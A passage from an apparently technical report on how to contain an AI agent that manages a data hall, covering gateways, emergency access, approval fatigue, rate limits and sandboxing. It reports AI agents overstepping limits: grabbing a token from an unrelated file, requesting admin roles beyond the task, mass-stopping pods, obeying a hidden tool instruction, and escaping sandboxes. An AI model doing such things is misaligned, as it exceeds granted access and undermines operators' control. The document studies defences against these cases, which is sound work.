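Suppose the pump manufacturer has a support contract and asks for remote access. NCSC's paper on anti-patterns describes how this often goes wrong. The customer provides a jump host that opens onto the whole internal network and relies on the supplier's staff to touch only their own product. Anyone who breaks into the supplier can then reach the whole network.

ETSI's rules prevent most of this. The supplier has no permanent access. The hall's staff open the connection for a particular fault, and only to the equipment concerned. The hall keeps the credentials, changes them as soon as the work is finished, and keeps records of the access for at least 12 months. The supplier's engineer must use a physical privileged workstation. NCSC's guide adds that the engineer should connect to an intermediary in a separate part of the network, so that the pump controllers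 never accept a connection from outside. If the pump maker then reports a break-in, the hall can cut off that company and leave the other suppliers connected.

A technician who comes in person brings a different risk, because, as ETSI points out, a laptop that connects to an isolated machine one day and the office network the next can carry malicious data between them. The hall's operator can reduce this risk by lending technicians a workstation. Maintenance software for industrial equipment is often old, so ETSI recommends running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the workstation that keeps the software separate from everything else. The workstation should accept only USB adapters whose hardware identifiers are on an approved list.

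### Doors, cabinets and the second person

Physical protection usually comes in layers, with fewer people allowed through each one. For example, a cleaner can enter the building but not the hall, and a pump technician can enter the hall but not open a server cabinet. *Servers And Network Devices* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires government agencies to lock servers in cabinets, control the keys, and secure the room whenever no authorised staff are in it. Agencies must also write a site security plan that includes end-of-day checks and how staff respond to alarms. Layers slow down an outsider and limit where a visitor can go, but they don't stop someone with a valid key to every layer.

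Interlocked doors are meant to stop a stranger from following an employee in. Two doors enclose a small space, and the second opens only after the first has closed. The space needs a weight sensor or a camera to confirm that only one person is in it, since otherwise two people can squeeze through together. The doors do not check what a person is carrying. They also have to let people out in a fire, so someone could set off the alarm to open them.

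A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone. Its purpose, according to GCSB's manual, is two-person integrity, which means that at least one other person witnesses every action. Agencies that use such zones must put up signs and secure every entrance. Having a second person present makes it difficult for one resentful employee to plug in a device unseen. The second person can also catch honest mistakes, such as pulling the cable from server 221 instead of server 212. The rule does not stop two people who have agreed to break the rules, and a witness who doesn't know what the cable does provides little protection. The people in the room also cannot see a command that arrives over the network.

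The two-person rule is hard to follow in a hall with two operators per shift. If both go in, nobody is at the control desk, and the agent's requests for approval have to wait. If each operator independently misses 5% of shifts, at least one is missing on about 10% of shifts, and then nobody may enter without outside help. A security guard could act as the witness, but a guard can confirm only which cabinet the operator opened, not whether the work inside was correct. A sensible compromise would be to limit the no-lone zone to the cabinets that hold the gateway, the supervisor and the logs.

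### Control below the operating system

Someone who can reach a server's baseboard management controller over the network hardly needs to enter the hall. The controller is a small separate processor on the motherboard that stays active even when the server is shut down. It can switch the power, monitor the server's sensors and firmware, and let an administrator read the logs, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that organisations often neglect the controller's passwords, firmware updates and network separation.

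According to NSA, attackers who take over the controller's firmware can control the server remotely and bypass the usual security software, because the controller works beneath the operating system. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports that an intruder could, for example, alter data on attached disks or disable Secure Boot, which stops a machine from starting with unapproved software. The intruder could also disable the Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects keys and helps verify what software the machine started with.

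The agent should have no connection to the controllers' network, because the gateway and the supervisor also run on servers that have controllers. An agent that could reach those controllers could restart the gateway's machine or start it from a different disk. All the limits on the agent would then depend on software that the agent could replace.

The agent still needs a way to restart server 212, and the gateway can do this for it. The agent sends a request with the server's number. The gateway checks that the number is on a list of permitted servers, which excludes the machines running the gateway, the supervisor and the logs, and then sends the power command itself. This lets the agent restart servers without giving it access to their firmware or start-up settings.

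The controllers need protection from each other as well. NSA's *Performing Out of Band Network Management* (2020) recommends a physically separate management network as the most secure design, and treats the ordinary operational network as untrusted. But a separate network can still have what NCSC's paper calls a management bypass, a common mistake in which an organisation puts careful barriers between its systems and then plugs all their management ports into a single switch. With 400 controllers on one switch, an intruder who takes over one of them can try to break into the other 399 directly. Dividing the controllers into groups with separate credentials would limit the damage.

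### The outage of 4 October 2021

Engineers also use a management network to make repairs, so it has to work when other systems do not. Facebook's did not on 4 October 2021, when Facebook and its sister services went offline for six to seven hours.

Facebook (2021) published an engineering account the next day. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the company's private network between its data centres, and accidentally disconnected all of it. Facebook's audit tool was meant to stop such mistakes, but a bug let the command through. The magazine Communications of the ACM asked for details and got none, so the specific command, tool and bug remain unknown outside the company.

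The first failure caused a second. Facebook's name servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, were still running but could no longer reach the data centres. When that happens, they are designed to withdraw the routes that the rest of the internet uses to reach them. Facebook therefore became unreachable, and many of the engineers' repair tools stopped working because they relied on the same name servers.

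The normal route into the data centres was down, and so was the out-of-band network. Facebook does not explain why the second one failed. It sent engineers to the buildings, but its own security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. Once the backbone was working, the engineers restored services gradually, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have endangered the electrical systems. They had practised restoring services in drills that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but no drill had simulated the loss of the backbone.

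Facebook's engineers think much better security every day is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable for a social network, but there is less time to recover in a hall full of hot servers.

A later history of the outage by Zof AI places the badge trouble at Facebook's offices, though retellings often say that dead badges locked engineers out of the data centres. Facebook's own account does not mention badges. The Canadian telecoms company Rogers made the same underlying mistake. When it lost its network in 2022, its out-of-band network turned out to depend on the ordinary one, according to the Internet Society, and engineers again had to travel to the equipment.

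An out-of-band network can work independently of the production network. APNIC's *Out-of-Band network design for service provider networks* (2024) describes one made of inexpensive routers that staff can still reach over the internet if every production device is offline. That internet connection is another access point for the list.

### What has to stay out of the agent's reach

In the data hall, the command that cuts off the operators could come from the agent, and the gateway could have a bug just as Facebook's audit tool did. Let W be everything the agent can change, and D everything the operators depend on to get in and regain control. The hall is safe from a lockout by its own agent only if the two have nothing in common:

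D ∩ W = ∅

D is larger than it first appears. A door lock depends on a badge reader, which depends on a server with the list of valid badges, which in turn depends on a network switch and a power supply. ZPE Systems describes a night when a rollback on its own network failed because one service had upgraded automatically in the background. The name servers went down, and the door badges stopped working. The account is partly an advertisement, since ZPE sells the kind of out-of-band equipment that it says rescued it, but the chain of dependencies is ordinary.

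The data hall's agent has write access to the power switches and the network equipment, so it could lock the operators out without sending a command to a lock. To save energy, it might switch off a lightly used rack that happens to contain the badge server. Cutting power to the locks is also dangerous, because some locks open when they lose power and let anyone in, while others stay shut and keep the operators out.

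The agent must not have write access to door locks, badges, cameras or emergency access, or to the power, network and name servers they use. The cameras provide the evidence of who came in, and an agent told to free up disk space might well delete old recordings. The hall needs a small separate circuit for these systems, with its own battery, switch and mobile connection, which neither the agent nor the gateway can control. The exit should also open with a plain mechanical handle.

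A diagram of the dependencies will probably miss some. A more reliable check is to move the work elsewhere on a quiet night, switch off everything the agent can switch off, and see whether a badge still opens the door.

### Emergency accounts

Emergency access, also called break-glass access, is a protected route for operators when the normal way of administering the room has failed. NCSC's *Protecting how you administer cloud services* distinguishes it from high-risk access, which means administering a critical component during normal operation. A routine change to the gateway's rules is high-risk access, so the operator should use the workstation and the jump host. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* gives examples of emergencies, such as a failure of the login system or of multi-factor login, or a ransomware attack during which staff have disabled their own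 tools to protect them.

Jisc, which provides IT services to British colleges and universities, advises creating a separate local account on each system, with a long random password. Local accounts can still work if the central login service has failed. Jisc suggests keeping the passwords away from the IT team, for instance in a safe in the principal's office, or, better, splitting each password between two senior people. Splitting a password prevents one person from misusing it, but the absence of either holder can block a repair.

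For the data hall, the emergency passwords should be on paper in a sealed, numbered envelope, in a safe outside the hall. A password manager running on the hall's servers would fail along with them. If the accounts need a second factor, it should be a hardware key in the same safe, not an app that needs the network. DWP requires automatic password changes for built-in privileged accounts that it cannot disable, but exempts emergency ones, presumably because an automatic change would make the paper copy useless. No machine that the hall's agent can read should hold a copy, because the agent at PocketOS found its powerful token in an unrelated file.

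An emergency account that nobody has tried may not work. After the Facebook outage, a contributor to the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network engineers, reminded colleagues to print their emergency contacts, arrange a backup conference line, and know who lives closest to the site and what happens if that person is ill or on holiday. The contributor also told them twice to test the backup. A useful drill in the data hall would disconnect the main network and the login service, then have the operators open the envelope and log in to a pump controller, a power switch and the gateway. DWP's policy requires continuity plans to explain how privileged access will work during a disruption, and such a drill is a better basis for that explanation than a diagram.

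Every use needs an audit, because an intruder would want an account that bypasses the normal controls. NCSC's guide calls for the highest-priority alarm whenever anyone tries to use one. The alarm has to travel by a route that works in an emergency, such as a text message over the mobile network, because an alarm that depends on the hall's own network would fail if that network went down. Afterwards, someone other than the person who used the account should compare the recorded commands with the reason given, change the password and seal a new envelope. Regularly checking the envelope numbers would reveal whether anyone had secretly opened one.

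The drill also shows how long emergency access takes. Suppose the cooling loop holds two tonnes of water and its chillers stop at full load. The water warms by 400 / (4.19 × 2,000), or about 0.05 °C per second (roughly 3 °C a minute). It was leaving the servers at 39.5 °C, so it passes the 45 °C limit in about two minutes, while an operator would still be opening the safe.

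## What should the AI be allowed to change, and who decides?

A person can rarely correct a bad command within two minutes, so the hall's owners have to decide in advance which commands the agent may give. Governments and suppliers disagree about how much to allow.

Microsoft was already selling an agent that could restart production systems when CISA (2026) announced the six agencies' guidance on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because agents can behave in ways their designers did not foresee and act faster than people can monitor them. They add that tests of agents are immature and that a small change of wording can alter the result. Until this improves, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

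The suppliers argue that agents get more work done, and that strict limits backfire. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes programmers who tire of approving commands and switch to a mode with no restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips the prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Both companies sell such tools, and programmers are not data-hall operators, but it is reasonable to worry that staff may turn to an unsupervised agent if the approved one is too restricted to be useful.

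Anthropic and the agencies disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The agencies recommend graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts with little access, gains more as evidence accumulates, and loses some after failures. This is hard to square with their low-risk rule, since an agent that may never do anything risky has little more access to gain. The two are easier to reconcile if risk depends on the action and its limits rather than on the equipment. Restarting one idle server is low-risk even in a hall where cutting the power would be a disaster. The agencies might not accept this reading for a hall that serves a hospital.

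OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has a useful measure for setting those limits, the "maximum completed effect". This is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For an agent with unlimited write access to the data hall, that outcome is a loss of power to the whole hall. The owners should decide the largest effect they could tolerate and set the limits to match. The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

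### From request to restart

Suppose server 212 has stopped responding and the agent tries to restart it. The agent must first prove its identity. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. If the agent shared an account with other programs, the operators could not tell from the log which one had acted, or disable the agent without disabling the others.

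The agent should not hold a long-lived credential. The supervisor can instead issue a signed statement, valid for five minutes, that this program is the hall's agent. The token that the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file would have been useless if it had expired the day PocketOS created it. OpenAI also advises keeping credentials out of the text that the model reads, because the model could repeat them.

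Next, the agent submits a structured request with separate fields for the action, the target, any value to set, and the task it belongs to. Another field can hold the agent's reason, but only for people to read. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic removes its agent's own messages from what its automatic reviewer sees, so that the agent cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision. If a gateway's decisions took the agent's reasons into account, the agent could influence them in the same way.

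The gateway then makes five checks and refuses anything that its rules do not expressly allow:

| Check | Restart server 212 | Set the pumps to 50% speed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The supervisor's statement is genuine and current | The same |
| Action | Restarts are on the agent's list, but firmware changes are not | Speed changes are on the list, but sensor settings are not |
| Target | Server 212 is on the list, but the gateway's own machine is not | The cooling pumps are on the list |
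| Range | An ordinary restart from the usual disk | At least P / 628, so 50% passes at a load of 200 kW and fails at 400 kW |
| Rate | At most 8 restarts in any ten minutes | At most one change in five minutes |

If the request passes, the gateway obtains a credential that covers this one restart and expires within a minute. The gateway sends the command itself, so the agent never receives the credential. Microsoft recommends that every system further along the path check permissions again on each call instead of trusting the program before it. This all assumes that a compromised agent cannot tamper with the gateway.

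Finally, the gateway records who made the request, under which role, what the gateway decided and what happened to server 212. Microsoft warns that a log containing only the model's replies is useless to an investigator. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that only 20% of the 203 developers surveyed logged or audited what their coding agents did.

### Acting on someone's behalf

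When a technician asks the agent to restart a server, the gateway needs the identity of both, because it is safe to allow only what both are permitted to do. RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging one token for another, allows a single token to identify them both. The supervisor sends the login service a token for the technician and a token for the agent. The login service returns a new token that identifies the technician as the person served and the agent as the one acting. This token can also be restricted, for example to use only at the gateway and only for restarting server 212. If the technician is only permitted to read temperatures, the login service can refuse to issue the token.

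The standard lets the login service issue a new token as broad as the old one, which would give the agent all of the technician's permissions. It also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the technician. The log would then attribute the agent's mistakes to the technician, so the hall should not allow impersonation. When the agent acts on its own schedule, the token can name the standing task and its owner.

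Naming the task matters because an action can be permitted and still fall outside the task. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. An agent told to repair server 212 should not restart server 213, even if both are on its list of permitted servers.

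### Separate roles for reading and acting

The agencies also recommend dividing an agent system into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the data hall, the reader would go through logs, tickets and manuals but could not request changes. The actuator could send requests to the gateway but would receive only short findings in a fixed format, such as "server 212, no response, five minutes". An instruction planted in a log would reach only the reader, which cannot act on it. An attacker might still cause the reader to report a healthy server as frozen, but could not make it pass on an instruction that doesn't fit the format.

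Microsoft describes how this separation tends to break down. A team gives an agent permission to read, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it a broad write role instead of designing a narrow one. Nobody narrows the role afterwards.

The agent's tools need limits too. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to other programs. The programs that provide the tools, called MCP servers, often run with all the permissions of the user who started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works like the permissions on an Android phone. Each MCP server comes with a list of what it needs, such as reading files or using the network, and runs in a container, an isolated environment that blocks anything not on the list.

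Writing such lists by hand is slow, so the researchers had an AI write them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers, but 74% got no reply, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% seems to rest on about 21 clear verdicts, 17 of them favourable. A comparison with lists that two of the researchers wrote for 48 servers is stronger evidence. The AI agreed with them on 787 of 816 permissions. Most of its errors were missing permissions, which would break a tool rather than expose the hall.

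AgentBound blocked the tested attacks that tried to reach files or network addresses outside the list, and added at most about 0.6 milliseconds to an average operation. It did not stop attacks that stayed within the permissions. In one of these, a tool for telling the time carried a hidden instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments, and the agent did so through a payment tool it was allowed to use. A pump tool with permission to contact the pumps could set a damaging speed in the same way, so the gateway still has to check that the speed is within the allowed range.

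An agent must also be unable to change its own permissions in the access matrix, which it could otherwise do even without hostile intent. Anthropic reports that Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the company's automatic reviewer stopped it. The agencies would also stop agents from delegating work without approval unless the delegation expires and is recorded, since an agent could otherwise act through a more powerful helper. In the data hall, the agent must be unable to change the gateway's rules, the list of permitted servers, or any file the supervisor reads when it starts.

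### Approving the exact change

An agent can prepare a change without having the power to apply it. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that may write a fix and submit it for review, but may not merge it into the main code. The approval must apply to the exact change that the reviewer saw. In the data hall, this could work as follows:

1. The agent submits a plan with every command, target and value, and the conditions under which the plan is safe.
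2. The gateway saves the plan and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. An operator reads the saved plan and signs the hash. The signature works once and expires after, say, 15 minutes.
4. Before applying the plan, the gateway computes the hash again, compares it with the signed one, and checks the conditions.

The hash the operator signs has to cover everything that will run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is in that file. If the hash covered only the command, the agent could rewrite the file after the operator signed.

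Conditions in the hall can also change while the plan stays the same. Suppose an operator approves a pump speed of 40% at 02:50, when the load is 200 kW and the minimum safe speed is 32%. At 03:00 a large job starts, raising the load to 400 kW and the minimum safe speed to 64%. Applying the approved plan would now overheat the water. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

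*Mind the Gap* (2025) studied this problem in AI agents and describes three remedies: rewriting the user's request so that the agent checks the situation again immediately before acting, merging the check and the action into one tool, and monitoring for changes in between. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that combining them reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% on a set of 66 tasks. Two thirds of the flaws remained, which is a good reason to have the gateway do the final check rather than rely on the model to remember it. Even then, a job could start between the check and the command. Holding back new jobs while the pumps change speed could close that gap.

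### Rate limits

Checking each request separately does not catch a fault that repeats. Suppose the agent misreads its measurements and concludes that all 400 servers have frozen. Each restart request looks valid, and at one per second the agent would restart every server in under seven minutes. If the operators need 30 minutes to notice the problem, find the cause and stop the agent, they will be too late to prevent any of the restarts.

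Now suppose the gateway allows restarts of at most 2% of the servers, or 8, in any ten minutes. During the same 30 minutes, the agent can restart

8 × 30 / 10 = 24

servers, and the other 376 keep running. The phrase "in any ten minutes" is important. With a counter that resets at fixed times, the agent could restart 8 servers just before a reset and 8 just after it, for a total of 32 in the half hour. The limit must also apply to the hall as a whole, since ten helper agents with separate allowances could restart 240.

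Even 8 restarts can do serious damage if those servers hold every copy of a database, so the gateway should also limit restarts within each service. Under the rate limit, restarting all 400 servers after a security update would take more than eight hours unless an operator temporarily raised the limit. A rate limit also can't prevent a disaster that takes only one command, such as cutting the main power feed.

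Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The company's automatic reviewer caught the commands. If it had missed them, a 2% limit would have held the first batch to about 40 pods.

### One approver or two

A gateway can allow a request, refuse it or ask a person. OpenAI applies this to its own coding agent's network access, allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. For the data hall, the division might be:

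| Change | Can the operators undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pump speed within the safe range | Yes, in seconds | The gateway's rules |
| Restart of an idle server | Yes, in minutes | The gateway's rules |
| Restart of a server with jobs running | No, unsaved work is lost | One operator |
| Change to network routes | Usually, unless it cuts off the operators | One operator |
| Power cut to a rack, or deletion of stored data | Often not | Two people |
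| Wider permissions for the agent | Yes, but perhaps too late | Two people, and only if a person makes the request |
| Deletion of logs | No | The gateway refuses |

The agencies call for human approval where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. For the highest-stakes actions, they also call for several agents to agree, but not for a second person to approve. The two-person rows follow DWP's rule for its most sensitive privileges. If a shift has two operators, a two-person request occupies both, so an on-call manager might have to be the second approver.

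### How carefully people approve

An approval protects the hall only if the operator would refuse a bad request. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably harmless. It therefore showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command per session, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

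Anthropic was promoting that reviewer as a replacement for the prompts, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose. Operators responsible for a real hall might do better. But the stakes were equally low at the start and end of a session, so low stakes do not explain why the testers got worse.

High stakes do not reliably make people careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm did this more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. The developers reported their own habits and were not a representative sample, and the survey cannot show why the two groups differed. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61%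 often approved actions without close review.

Records of real work show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The AI's code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

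Adding a second approver helps less than one might expect. If each person catches 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, two people catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

of them. Even that is optimistic, because someone who can see a colleague's approval is likely to trust it.

### Asking less often

If attention runs out, asking about everything may be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then tires. After ℓ requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous one is

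r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C))

With C = 25, this falls to 60% after 45 requests and to its minimum of 20% after 65. In a test on 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when every action was sent to this reviewer, compared with 42% when 64% of the actions were sent. In the model, an attacker could also wear the reviewer out with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the result supports asking less often but doesn't establish how often to ask.

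The AI can ask for approval less often if people approve whole plans instead of single steps. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently pay more attention to plans, though they may reject many because they dislike the approach, not because they spot a danger. A vague plan can also hide a harmful step, and the signed hash addresses this only if the plan lists the actual commands.

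Another way is to let users mark commands as always allowed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this silently widens what the agent may do. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which in practice lets the agent run almost anything.

### Better prompts, second reviewers and planted errors

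Operators may also make better decisions if the prompt describes what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing whether an action can be undone, but warns that more information does not always make supervision easier. A prompt for the data hall could read "Restart servers 201 to 208. Three jobs will stop and lose their work." The gateway should write this text from its own records, because the agent's description could be wrong or misleading.

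A second AI can review requests without getting tired. In a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed permission to go beyond the agent's sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7, so people had far fewer requests to handle. In tests with artificial examples, it refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues stress that such a review is no guarantee, since testers managed to mislead the model.

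In Anthropic's earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that a tired human reviewer adds little to an automatic one. The automatic reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so 110 would have passed both checks. The data hall's operators should therefore use fixed rules in the gateway, and limits built into the machines, wherever they can state in advance what must never happen.

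For the decisions that remain with people, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and not letting anyone approve a request they benefit from. Yu and colleagues would add a second inspection when someone has approved a long run of requests. With two operators per shift, rotation is difficult, and so is finding an impartial approver, since both operators benefit when a quick restart ends an alarm.

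Planted errors are more practical, but they take up some of the attention they are meant to measure, and operators may learn to recognise them. The gateway must also discard any planted request that an operator approves. If several operators approve a planted request to stop the last running pump, the hall should have a rule that automatically refuses such requests.

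## What should separate the AI from the equipment and from its supervisor?

A rule against stopping the last running pump protects the data hall only while the agent cannot change the rule. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined had no real boundary around their access checks. The data hall needs two boundaries. One surrounds the supervisor and must hold even after the agent has taken over the machine it runs on. The other is in the network and lets the agent reach the pumps only through the gateway.

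### Six levels of isolation

Programs on the same computer share a kernel, which they need for almost everything they do outside their own memory. Each request to the kernel, such as to open a file, is a system call. A fault in anything two programs share can let one interfere with the other, so isolation works by reducing what the agent shares with other programs.

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) give approximate start-up times for the first four levels in the table. They built the tool in the first row, so the comparison may favour it. A hypervisor is a program that runs virtual machines.

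| Level | What the agent shares with the supervisor | What must work correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Sandlock) | The kernel, the hardware and any permitted files | The kernel and the sandbox program | 6 ms to start |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel and the hardware | The kernel and the container software | 300 ms to start |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The hardware and a small part of the kernel | gVisor and that part of the kernel | 200 ms to start, and some programs run slowly or fail |
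| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor, the host's kernel and the processor | 100 ms to start, on a processor that supports virtual machines |
| Hardware-protected virtual machine | The processor and its firmware | The processor and its firmware | Recent hardware and slower data transfer |
| Separate physical host | The network, power and cooling | The network equipment and the server controllers | A second server |

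Start-up time matters for a coding agent, which may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting them would take 9 seconds of every minute with Docker and 0.2 seconds with Sandlock. The data hall's agent can run for weeks after a single start, so the operators can ignore start-up time and choose stronger isolation.

Sandlock restricts an ordinary Linux program without giving it its own machine or container. Before the program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel a list of the files and network ports the program may use and the system calls it may never make, and the kernel enforces these rules. When a decision depends on what the program does later, such as which address it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the call and passes it to Sandlock's own supervisor, a separate process. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the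 program cannot switch to another address after the check. This raises the median time for a short message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds.

Sandlock can also give each step of a job different permissions. One step might read strangers' text with no network access, and the next might use the network without seeing that text. The data hall's reader and actuator could work this way. Wang and Zheng caution that Sandlock limits what each step can do but not what that step passes to the next.

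In ten checks, Sandlock allowed or blocked every action as its rules required, but none of the checks was an attempt to break out. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel and do not consider faults in it. For hostile programs on a machine that several customers share, they recommend a small virtual machine instead. Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to test completely, but the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. The hall has only one customer, but the agent may look for ways around its limits, so process restrictions should be an inner layer at most.

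Containers have the same weakness, because the agent and the supervisor still share a kernel. gVisor reduces the risk with a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the agent's system calls. A small virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. However, agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026, *Airlock*).

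An ordinary virtual machine keeps the program inside it away from the host, but whoever controls the host can read and change the memory of every virtual machine on it. An agent that escaped to the host could therefore rewrite a supervisor running in another virtual machine. Running the supervisor in a hardware-protected virtual machine prevents this, because the processor stops even the host from reading or changing that machine's memory.

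### Airlock

Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, uses two hardware-protected virtual machines. One holds the agent, its tools and its helper agents, and the other holds the supervisor. The design assumes that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel of its virtual machine. It also assumes that the host is hostile and may be helping the agent.

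The agent's machine can reach the network and disk only through two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files, and the supervisor's machine runs the other end of both. When the machines start, each gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its starting software. If the policies agree, the firmware sets aside a block of memory that only these two machines can use. It also removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host and refuses later changes to the policies. Outsiders can verify the arrangement through attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of which software a machine started with.

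When the agent tries to open a secure web connection, four things happen:

1. A small program next to the agent intercepts the request and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
3. The supervisor's machine records the connection and waits for an outside ledger to confirm the record.
4. The supervisor's machine opens the connection through its own network card.

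The agent gains nothing by taking over the program in the first step, because the supervisor treats everything it receives as an untrusted request. Only the supervisor can open connections between the two machines. The agent's whole file system is also on the supervisor's side, where a separate program checks each file request against a list of permitted paths.

The real credentials stay on the supervisor's machine, and the agent has only fake ones. When the agent sends a request to an approved destination, the supervisor substitutes the real credentials. If PocketOS had stored its tokens this way, the agent that searched its files would have found only a fake. But if the policy had approved requests to Railway, the supervisor would have supplied the real token for the delete command too.

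### Airlock's audit records

Airlock also has to preserve evidence in case the supervisor's machine is compromised. It records the policies in force, every decision about a file, every connection the agent requests and every connection that leaves the machine. To save space, it combines the reads and writes of an open file into one record.

Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so if someone changes an old record, the hash in the next one no longer matches. Every two seconds, Airlock sends the latest batch to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Airlock adds a record every ten seconds even if nothing has happened, so an inspector can tell an idle agent from a broken log.

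An intruder who takes over the supervisor's machine can write false records from then on, but cannot alter those already in the ledger. The intruder could also erase records of the last few seconds of file accesses and unencrypted web requests, because these go ahead without waiting for the ledger. A ledger entry holds at most 8 kilobytes, and if a batch of records is bigger, the ledger keeps only a count and a combined hash for the records that do not fit. If the intruder deleted the local copies of those records, the ledger would still show that they had existed, but their contents would be lost.

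A command to a pump in the data hall is more like a new connection than a file access, because nobody can recall it after it is sent. The gateway should therefore record the command before sending it.

### What Airlock costs and what it leaves out

The two machines have to signal each other whenever data is waiting. A signal and its reply took 38.5 microseconds through the host and 9.9 through Airlock's direct route. Large transfers became slower, with socket throughput (the rate at which data moves over a connection) 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in one virtual machine. File operations lost at most 14% of their performance, except that small writes took 2.5 times as long when a program forced each one onto the disk before continuing.

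The separation would slow most agents only slightly, because they spend most of their time waiting for the model. Across 12 tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds (7%), and to 95.0 seconds with the audit ledger on. The tests did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

Airlock's overhead would matter even less in the data hall. If the hall's sensors sent 10,000 100-byte readings a second, they would need 8 megabits per second, and Airlock's slowest socket test reached 4,100 megabits per second. Waiting for the ledger adds 259 milliseconds to each new connection. In that time, the cooling water warms by about 0.01 °C, even at full load with the chillers stopped.

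None of these measurements come from the hardware Airlock is meant for. No commercial processor with Arm's version of this protection was available, so the researchers used an emulator to check that Airlock works and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost board that imitates the protection in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. They tested Airlock's functions and speed but not its resistance to attacks, so the case for its security rests on an analysis of the design.

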